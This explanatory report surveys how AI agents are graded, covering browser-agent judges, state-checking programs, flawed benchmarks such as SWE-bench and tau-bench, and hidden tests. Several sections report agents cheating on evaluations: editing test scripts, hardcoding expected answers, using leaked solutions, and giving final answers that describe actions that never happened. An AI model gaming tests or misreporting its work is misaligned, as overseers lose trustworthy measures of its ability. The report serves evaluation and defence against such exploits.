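An automatic warning costs less, but it works only when the result looks wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a program that compares the results of an agent's tool calls with patterns from normal use. When a result looks suspicious, such as a negative price, the program adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. On tasks where tools returned faulty results, agents across four models completed 28.1% with these warnings and 10.9% without them. In a separate comparison, the warnings added 7% to the cost, whereas having a second model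 review each action added 498% and helped less.

When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of other tools and kept the warning, the measurable benefit in their tests disappeared. The program also flagged only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text. Forged "Saved" replies are designed to look plausible, so such a program would probably miss many of them.

No study has measured how much extra work it takes a browser agent to read the record after each change. Recordings of people doing BreakingWeb tasks give a rough idea of how much extra work recovery takes. On first attempts, the median time was 8% longer with a disturbance than without, and the median number of clicks, keystrokes and other browser events was 27% higher. These figures cover every kind of disturbance and include failed attempts. For a company, writing the checks may be more work than running them. As Mansoor and colleagues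 point out, a program can't tell from a request alone which records should change, so someone has to specify this for each kind of task.

Reading the record a second time can also mislead an agent, because some systems take a moment to show a change. An agent that reads too early may see the old record and repeat an action that had already worked. Waiting before the check reduces this risk, as does attaching a unique code to each request, if the server uses the code to ignore repeats. A payment or an order needs this protection more than marking an e-mail as read does, because marking it twice does no harm.

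An agent that rereads stored records still has to know what should have happened. Rereading the five invoices would not reveal a change to a sixth message. Among the text-reading agents' finished runs with a missing change, about 37% came from tasks whose main difficulty was picking the right item. In one of these tasks, Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value product with a five-star rating, but it bought a look-alike that the disturbance had added. Rereading the order would have shown that the server had stored it, but the agent believed it had chosen the right product.

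## Browser agents graded from screenshots and final answers

Yin and colleagues ran BreakingWeb's websites themselves, so they could look up what each server had stored. Most people who grade browser agents cannot do this. On a live shop or airline website, they have only the agent's final answer and a recording of its screens, so an error that misled the agent can mislead them too.

### Three ways to grade a run

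Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable hotel room for 12 May and report the price. The agent replies that it has booked a room for £84. There are three usual ways to grade this run:

- **Matching the final answer.** A program compares the reply with the expected price. If £84 is right, the run passes, even if the agent only looked up the price and never booked the room.
- **Showing screenshots to a judge model.** The model can see the confirmation page. It can't see whether the server stored the booking, or whether a page of results that the agent never opened listed a cheaper room.
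- **Reading the stored state.** A program looks up the booking in the hotel's database and checks the room, date and price. It would notice a missing booking, but it checks only what its author thought to include. It also has little to read when the task is just to find something out, because such a task changes no record.

When these kinds of evidence conflict, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes by the stored state, because an agent's own account is the easiest to fake.

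### People grade agents on live websites

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of almost 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted these figures, partly because the WebVoyager judge model's grades often differed from people's. They assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people grade every run by six agents. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, fell from a reported 87% on WebVoyager to 61% on the new tasks, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, fell from 89% to 30%.

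Stricter grading explains only part of the fall, because the new tasks were also harder. Xue and colleagues tested a very simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. Isolating the effect of the grading would require grading the same runs both ways.

The human graders also worked from screenshots and a list of the agent's actions. They could notice a wrong date or a forgotten filter, but not a form that the server had not saved, so even the 61% may include some false passes.

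Human grading is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge called WebJudge. A model lists the task's key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot for relevance, keeps the most relevant ones and uses them to judge whether the agent met the requirements. WebJudge agreed with human graders about 85% of the time, and its success rates differed from theirs by 3.8 points on average. Like the automatic citation checkers, it is therefore better at estimating an agent's overall success rate than at determining whether a particular booking went through.

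WebJudge does not read the agent's final answer. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, warns that including the answer causes many false passes, because it may describe things that never happened.

It is hard to say how far the rates have risen since. The leaderboard lists human and automatic grades separately, and Princeton's version, *Online Mind2Web*, has stopped adding new models. The comparison in *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 57.7% for an agent running on GPT-5. This is hard to compare with Operator's 61% because a judge model graded the GPT-5 agent, and Liu and colleagues caution that the test procedures behind their figures differ.

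### How judge models misread screens

The most detailed evidence on judge models' errors comes from a study of phone agents, which tap through apps much as browser agents click through pages. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps. People watched the recordings and labelled 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures. Wang and colleagues then paired each of six judging methods with each of five models and compared the 30 resulting judges' verdicts with the human labels.

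Agreement ranged from 76% to 91%, but judges with similar agreement could make very different mistakes. The table shows four of the judges. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge model and what it was shown | Agreed with people | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, up to 48 screenshots | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
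| GPT-5-mini, up to 48 screenshots | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all screenshots | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini, last screenshot and its layout data | 76.4% | 7% | 38% |

Even the best judge accepted about one in seven failed runs. When GPT-5-mini was shown only the last screen, it rejected more than a third of the successful runs, often because the proof had appeared earlier. Showing it nearly the whole run removed most of these false rejections but doubled the false passes. The instructions also differed between the two methods, so the screenshots may not explain the whole change.

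To find out what misled the judges, Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. They did this for two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and sorted the false passes into three types:

- **The screen only looks right.** The task was to find the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London on 31 August. The agent reached a results page with the right cities and date but never identified the cheapest flight. The judges accepted the page. This was the most common type for GPT-5-mini, with 8 of its 18 false passes.
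- **Part of the task is missing.** The agent had to create a note with a given name and text in a notes app. Both were on the screen, but the agent had not saved the note, so no file existed.
- **The result breaks a condition.** The agent had to find the nearest car park. It opened one from a list of search results, and no judge checked whether another was nearer. The same type covers wrong dates and quantities.

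Missing parts and broken conditions each made up 27 of Qwen's 71 false passes. The types overlap somewhat, since "cheapest" in the flight task is also a condition, but two people who independently sorted a sample of 30 errors agreed on 29. The overlap matters when choosing a remedy. A more careful reading of the screenshots could catch the flight error, because the recording shows that the agent never compared prices. The unsaved note is harder to catch because a screenshot may not show whether the file exists.

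GPT-5-mini had 30 false rejections and 18 false passes among these difficult runs. In 12 of the 30, the judges relied too much on the last screen. One agent created a folder as asked and then moved to another location, and the judges marked the folder as missing because the last screen didn't show it. In another 7, no screenshot showed the change. For example, an agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue. Another 9 came from an unusual definition of success. Asked to "start chatting", one agent opened a new conversation, which was all the benchmark required. The judges rejected the run because the agent hadn't sent a message, and a person could reasonably agree with them.

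These errors can spread to agents trained on a judge's verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained the same small agent four times, with rewards from either a state-reading program or one of three judge models. On the easier tasks, the agent trained with the program succeeded 54.6% of the time, compared with 39.9% to 45.4% for the others. The comparison favours the program because it also graded the final test.

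### A program that reads the stored state

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model with programs that grade an agent's work by inspecting files, settings and databases. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including web browsers and office software, and a coding agent wrote a grading program for each application. People graded completed runs of 120 tasks, and the judge model and the programs graded the same runs with the same checklist. The programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and the judge model agreed on 95 (79%).

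Much of the judge's trouble came from errors that are hard to see on the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent typed "alpha" and "beta" into one cell instead of two adjacent ones. The sheet looked almost right in the screenshot, but the program found the mistake by reading the cells. In another task, the evidence of failure was an error message that had scrolled out of view and a missing output file.

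On individual checklist items, the two methods were much closer, at 97.3% and 92.2% agreement. A task has about seven items on average and passes only if every item passes, so a small difference per item can become a large difference per task.

The choice of tasks also helps the programs. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that needed a visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. A judge model might have done better than a program on those. The program's advantage was smaller in the phone study, where a state-reading program graded one of the six collections of tasks. It matched the human labels on 94.6% of those runs, compared with 92.2% for the best of the three judge models used for training.

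The programs were less reliable when first written, agreeing with people on about 85% of the 120 tasks before Wei and colleagues repaired them. One program, which checked whether an agent had tagged three photographs in the photo editor darktable, looked for the tags in the wrong database file. It marked 4 of the task's 10 requirements as failed, although the agent had met them all. Wei and colleagues found such faults by running the programs alongside a judge model on 450 simpler tasks and investigating each disagreement. The program was at fault in 76 of the 159 tasks where they disagreed, so the judge model helped find errors in the programs even though it was the less accurate grader.

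Grading by stored state is hard mainly because someone has to write a program for each kind of task and must have access to the data. Models can do some of the writing, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model to eight coding systems and had each one write grading programs for customer-service tasks. They then compared the programs' verdicts with official verdicts that they had checked beforehand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, so the quality of such a program depends heavily on the system around the model. Better programs wouldn't solve the access problem, because a user who sends an agent to an airline's website can't run a program on the airline's database.

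### When doing nothing passes

A grading program can read the state correctly and still grade the task wrongly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for finding such faults, which the team applied to ten well-known benchmarks.

In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service representative and changes bookings or orders through software tools. Some customers ask for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. τ-bench passed any run on these tasks that left the database unchanged, so an agent that sent only empty replies passed all of them. These tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks, where the agent that sent empty replies outscored one running on GPT-4o, which had solved 35%. They make up only 6% of the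 retail tasks.

A grader that checks only the database can't tell a correct refusal from no work at all, because both leave the database unchanged. The grader also has to read the conversation to check that the agent told the customer why the change was impossible. BreakingWeb avoids the problem by giving no credit for an unchanged state.

Answer matching had a similar weakness in τ-bench. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the program only checked whether the reply contained certain text from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the whole database.

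Zhu and colleagues found related faults in WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. For some questions, its grading program accepts any reply that contains the right text, whatever else is in it. An agent asked for the price of one product could pass by listing every price on the page. Other tasks are impossible, and the agent is supposed to recognise this, but the judge model accepted an empty reply. Together, these faults raised agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2%, far less than the faults in τ-bench's airline tasks did.

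Grading faults can also lower scores. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, some of which use live websites. Its grading programs looked for particular elements on those pages, and 13 of the tasks broke when the websites changed their design or addresses. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks, that of UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. That estimate can hold only if the agent had done all 13 broken tasks correctly, since 13 is 28% of 46.

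### Equal scores, different mistakes

A final grade, even a correct one, does not show where a run went wrong. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built the WebStep benchmark to find this out. Its 1,800 tasks run on ten websites that the researchers host themselves. As the agent clicks and types, the website records each action as a meaningful step, such as running a search, opening a product or sending a message. Each task has exactly one right target, and many include look-alikes that differ from it only in a detail shown on their own pages, such as the seller.

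Chung and colleagues split success into two parts. An agent has found the target if the right item was the last one it opened before its first attempt to finish the task. The second rate is the share of those runs in which it then completed the task correctly. Three small agents had nearly equal final scores but differed in both parts:

| Agent | Final success | Found the target | Succeeded after finding it |
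|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |

UI-TARS found the target more often than GUI-Owl but made more mistakes afterwards. In one task, the agent had to find a colleague's message and react with a fire emoji. Fara never found the message, while GUI-Owl found it and chose the wrong emoji. Both runs fail under pass-or-fail grading, although Fara needs to search better and GUI-Owl needs to check its last click.

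The record also shows when an agent stopped too early or too late. Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task and looked for the last point where both were in the same state. In some failed runs, the agent completed the final action while the successful agent was still inspecting items. In others, the failing agent reached the point where it should have finished but kept searching and ended up elsewhere.

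This kind of grading needs a website built to record each step, so it can't be used on live sites. It also does little to show whether the agent was allowed to do what it did. *ST-WebAgentBench*, a 2024 benchmark from researchers at IBM, tests this. It attaches rules to each of 222 tasks in business software, such as getting the user's consent before certain actions, and counts a completed task as a success only if the agent followed every rule that applied. Taken together, the three openly available agents in the study broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed.

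A check of the final state can easily miss a rule the agent broke along the way. If the task is to delete a customer's record and a rule says to ask first, the database ends up the same whether or not the agent asked. The evidence is in the log of the agent's actions and messages, which the program that checks the final state may not read.

### Errors that developers disclose

OpenAI's system card for Operator, the safety document it published with the product in January 2025, describes a test of an early version without its safeguards. OpenAI gave the agent 100 prompts for common uses such as shopping and managing e-mail. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight within minutes, but the other five were potentially severe or hard to reverse. These five included sending an e-mail to the wrong person and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

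Operator's figure of 13 in 100 counts only harmful errors, so it excludes runs that simply got stuck. On Online-Mind2Web, which counted any incomplete task as a failure, Operator failed 39% of the time. The harmful-error count is closer to what a user would worry about, because an e-mail to the wrong person is worse than no e-mail.

OpenAI responded by having Operator ask the user to confirm important steps, and estimated that this reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. When asked to confirm, the user has only the screen to judge by, as the grader does. A user who reads the address can catch a wrong recipient, but can't tell whether the website will store what the agent submits.

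This is weak evidence about browser agents in everyday use. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of harmful errors could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. OpenAI also chose the prompts itself and tested a version that differed from the one it released. Once people used Operator on real websites, most of the records showing what it had changed were on other companies' servers.

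## Hidden tests that reject correct work, leak or are reused

In the cases so far, a held-out check caught faulty work that a visible check had accepted. But held-out checks have faults too, and an agent can't point them out because it never sees the test it failed. In 2026, OpenAI audited two leading coding benchmarks that use hidden tests and withdrew its support for both.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

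Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

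Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so any solution that uses another name fails. In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one set of tests came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three problems with a function, but the agent received a description of only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

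The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. Tasks with unfair tests are likely to be among them, since even a model that solves the problem will usually fail the test. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. The full rate could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Their tests can't be impossible to pass, though, since o3 passed them consistently.

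If none of the 82 tasks could be passed fairly, an agent could score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Agents can exceed that limit, because some models passed such tasks using knowledge from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one, from Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

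OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description. This is good evidence that all three were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many or how much this raised their scores. Such exposure helps more when a test unfairly requires a name that the issue doesn't give, because a model working only from the issue fails even if its code works.

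### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, it retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

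These rates cover the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. As a share of all tasks, OpenAI found faults in 16.4% of Verified and about 30% of Pro, although it searched Pro more widely. Comparing only the headline figures would make Pro, the newer benchmark, look cleaner.

Some SWE-bench Pro tests cover too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete work, so broken tasks can also raise a score. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Leaving these tasks out, both reviews found unfair tests or misleading descriptions in 23 to 25%. An individual's audit of the full set, posted as *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classified 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

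The best score, 80.3%, must also include passes on broken tasks. If 27.4 to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 66 to 73%. So at least 8 to 14 of the 80.3 points came from tasks that one of the reviews judged broken. The model may have guessed what the tests required, remembered it, or benefited from a weak test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied existing solutions.

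OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks test, so it benefits from the conclusion that some of the models' failures were unfair. But it also published evidence that its own model's score was inflated, and it withdrew its recommendation.

### Answers within the agent's reach

A hidden test also fails its purpose if the agent can access the test or its answers. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether the agent could access something it shouldn't have been able to, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a file without using it didn't count, but they included runs in which the grader rewarded an invalid submission, even if the agent had done nothing to cause this.

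The published counts add up to 431 such runs, or 18%, but 331 of them come from one benchmark, Frontier Science. They make up 67% of its 494 audited runs, all of which had received a pass. AutoLab had 24 such runs out of 36. Excluding Frontier Science, the overall share was about 5%. Even that isn't a typical rate, because for five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the researchers audited runs that already looked suspicious.

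The judge probably missed some cases. It found 29 of 38 Frontier Science runs that people had identified as copied from a source, and it wrongly flagged 2 of 12 that weren't copied. Five of the test sets had no cases. Four of these are internal suites, apparently belonging to Tencent, where some of the researchers work. Outsiders can't check that result, but it is plausible, since the answers to a private benchmark are harder to find.

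Leaks can greatly inflate scores. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues had a score for comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. The smallest was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched a published source averaged 0.850 and the other runs averaged 0.403. The leak may not account for that whole difference, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

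The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found much lower rates in its own records. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model meant to cheat. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that cheating produced a successful result in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. The rate was also about 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and it was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities. All three figures are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several models reviewed the records, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

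CAISI counted successes among all runs, including failed ones, whereas the Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, but later evidence suggests that the problem persists. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

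Some leaks are easy to close. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends removing anything from the agent's workspace that reveals the solution and preventing the agent from editing files that the grader uses. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so agents that tampered with them in CAISI's runs gained nothing. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access. It accepts that this doesn't suit every task, since some need the internet and a user's agent would normally have it.

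Besides keeping the tests secret, evaluators therefore have to separate the agent's workspace from the grader and check that the two are separate. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating this check whenever the tasks, the agent or the grader changes, because a stronger agent may find a leak that earlier ones missed.

### Catching an exploit is a different job

People often use held-out tests to catch agents that exploit the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with judge models that read the code. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 154 hard programming problems, each with a folder of tests that the agent could read and edit. They held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

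On the 145 problems with clear requirements, the published percentages imply that nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Only two were exploits. Four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which work for many inputs without solving the general problem.

The hidden tests also missed three of the five exploits on these problems. In two of the three, the agent's program failed both the visible and the hidden tests, so comparing the two results could not single it out. In the third, Gemini changed the test script, but its program was correct and passed the original tests.

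The hidden tests were right to reject the four honest programs for someone who needs working code, but those rejections are false alarms for someone looking for exploits. Conversely, Gemini's program works even though the agent tampered with the test. As with SpecBench, the test results show whether a program works, but only reading the code or the agent's log shows whether it is an exploit.

Judge models did that reading well. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that the held-out tests added very little. But the comparison includes only 12 known cases of hacking and is slightly biased in the judges' favour. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only programs that at least one method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would normally be counted as honest.

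The result also depends on how the researchers chose the hidden tests. A random part of a test suite misses much the same faults as the rest. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the original suite had no input that exposed them. Hidden tests written to combine features, like SpecBench's, can find faults that a random selection would miss.

Unfair tests may encourage exploits. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex wrote the expected answers into its program for four of these nine problems, but for only one of the other 145. The sample is small, but Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern. On some of the nine problems, writing in the expected answers was almost the only way to pass.

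### When agents write the checks

Writing hidden tests by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly let agents do it. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. Each task gave the agent one written requirement, the project's code and a reference program. The agent had to write checks for the requirement and choose the inputs to run them on.

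The researchers then ran the checks on several programs the agent had not seen. One broke the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed. The others satisfied it but differed from the reference in ways the requirement allowed. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected the wrong program and accepted the reference and every other correct one.

| Agent's model | Rejected the wrong program | Rejected a correct program | Faithful |
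|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

None of the four agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-sol caught the most faults, but it also rejected correct work more often than GLM-5.3, so the two were about equally faithful. The true rates are probably lower, because some checks counted as faithful may reject correct programs that no one has tried yet.

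A common cause was that the agents tested for whatever the reference program did, including things the requirement didn't mention. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by giving the agents a wrong program as the reference in 100 of the tasks. They told the agents to follow the requirement, not the program, but the share of faithful checks still fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's share fell from 52% to 21%, and its checks rejected the correct program in 31% of the tasks, up from 4%. This is a problem for anyone who asks an agent to test existing code, since the code may contain the error that the test should find.

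*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made the job harder by withholding the reference solution. An agent had to write a program that grades any attempt at a task, given the same instruction and environment as an agent doing the task. The benchmark has 222 tasks covering code, tool calls and changes to stored data. It tests the grading programs on 4,993 hidden attempts, 1,566 correct and 3,427 wrong.

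The main score adds the percentage of correct attempts that the program accepts to the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects, then subtracts 100. A program that rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. In a common setup, the 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Their programs rejected 79 to 96% of the wrong attempts but accepted only 21 to 70% of the correct ones. On tasks that change stored data, which resemble much of a browser agent's work, the programs accepted 28% of correct attempts on average.

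Most of these false rejections, 88 to 96% in records for nine of the models, came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task. One banking task asked the agent to submit a card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6 Astra's grading program left a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes off its list of permitted tools. All nine correct attempts used the look-up, so the program rejected them.

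Running the program on one correct attempt would often reveal such a fault. Astra tried this with its own attempt, but the test failed because Astra had used up its allowed test runs. It submitted the program anyway. In other cases, an agent's tests passed because it had tried only solutions that fitted its mistaken rule. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each mistake is.

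Agents in SpecGuardBench rejected correct work less often, perhaps because they had a correct program to test against. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Both benchmarks show that an evaluator who counts only the wrong programs a new test catches will overrate the test. Combining the rejections of several agent-written tests makes this worse, because it also combines their false rejections.

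### Twenty candidates and one hundred tests

A hidden test can be fair and secret and still give a misleading result if people use it repeatedly to choose between candidates. Suppose a team scores 20 versions of a coding agent on the same 100 hidden tests and keeps the best. Assume that each version would pass 70% of all possible tests and, for simplicity, that its passes and failures are independent of the others'.

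The scores will differ by chance. Their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 8.6 points, so the winner will score about 78 or 79% on average, although it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one version scores 75% or more is about 97%. On 100 new tests, the winner would average 70%.

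The table shows how the expected exaggeration depends on the number of candidates and tests.

| Equally good candidates | With 100 tests | With 400 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points |

Using four times as many tests halves the exaggeration. In practice, the exaggeration is often smaller than the table suggests, because versions of the same agent tend to fail the same tests. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 would appear about 6 points too good with 100 tests. If the candidates differ in ability, the winner is probably better than average, but its score still overstates the difference.

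In this example, the team itself has carried information from the tests into its choice, even though nobody has cheated and no agent has seen a test. If the team develops 20 variants of the winner and scores them on the same 100 tests, it will again favour versions that suit those tests. Agents can also fit their work to the tests when they receive a score after each attempt. Shao and colleagues cite an example from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which such feedback inflated the score by 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1.

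### Building a held-out check

To illustrate the remedies, suppose a travel company asks an agent to write a function that returns the three cheapest flights with free seats, cheapest first. The company wants to check the result with a hidden test.

Whoever writes the check should base it on the request, not on a finished program. The request doesn't specify how to order flights with the same price, or which to choose if two are tied for third place. If the company's own program puts the earlier departure first, a test that requires that program's exact list will reject other correct lists. The check should instead confirm that the function returns three different flights with free seats, that it leaves out no cheaper flight with free seats, and that the prices are in order. If the company cares how ties are broken, it should add a rule to the request the agent receives.

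The next step is to run the check on programs whose quality is already known. It should accept at least two correct programs that handle ties differently, because with only one, a check that accepts nothing but that program would go unnoticed. It should reject a program that includes full flights, one that sorts the wrong way, one that returns saved answers and one that returns nothing. Existing benchmarks often fail such trials. Yin and colleagues had to discard 45 of the 267 candidate tasks for VerifierBench because the original graders or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those 45, the grader counted skipped tests as passes.

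The company should then keep the check and its answers where the agent can't reach them, and run the check on a clean copy of the finished code. Beforehand, someone should search the agent's workspace for old solutions and test results. The agent may need to know that its work failed, but each detail it receives about a hidden test makes that test more like a visible one.

The company should also record every time a hidden score influences a decision. It can use one set of tests to choose among versions and a second, unused set to measure the chosen version. Once the second set has been used to make a choice, it no longer gives an unbiased score for the chosen version, and the company needs new tests. Running the old and new tests on the same version shows how much of any change in the score comes from the change of tests.

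New tests cost money, especially if people write them. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks with trained human graders and admits that this takes a lot of resources. A company with a small budget can keep its old tests as visible ones to catch regressions and spend its money on a small hidden set for important decisions. With only 100 tests, though, even a single version's score has a margin of error of about nine points, so the company shouldn't base a decision on a difference of two or three points.
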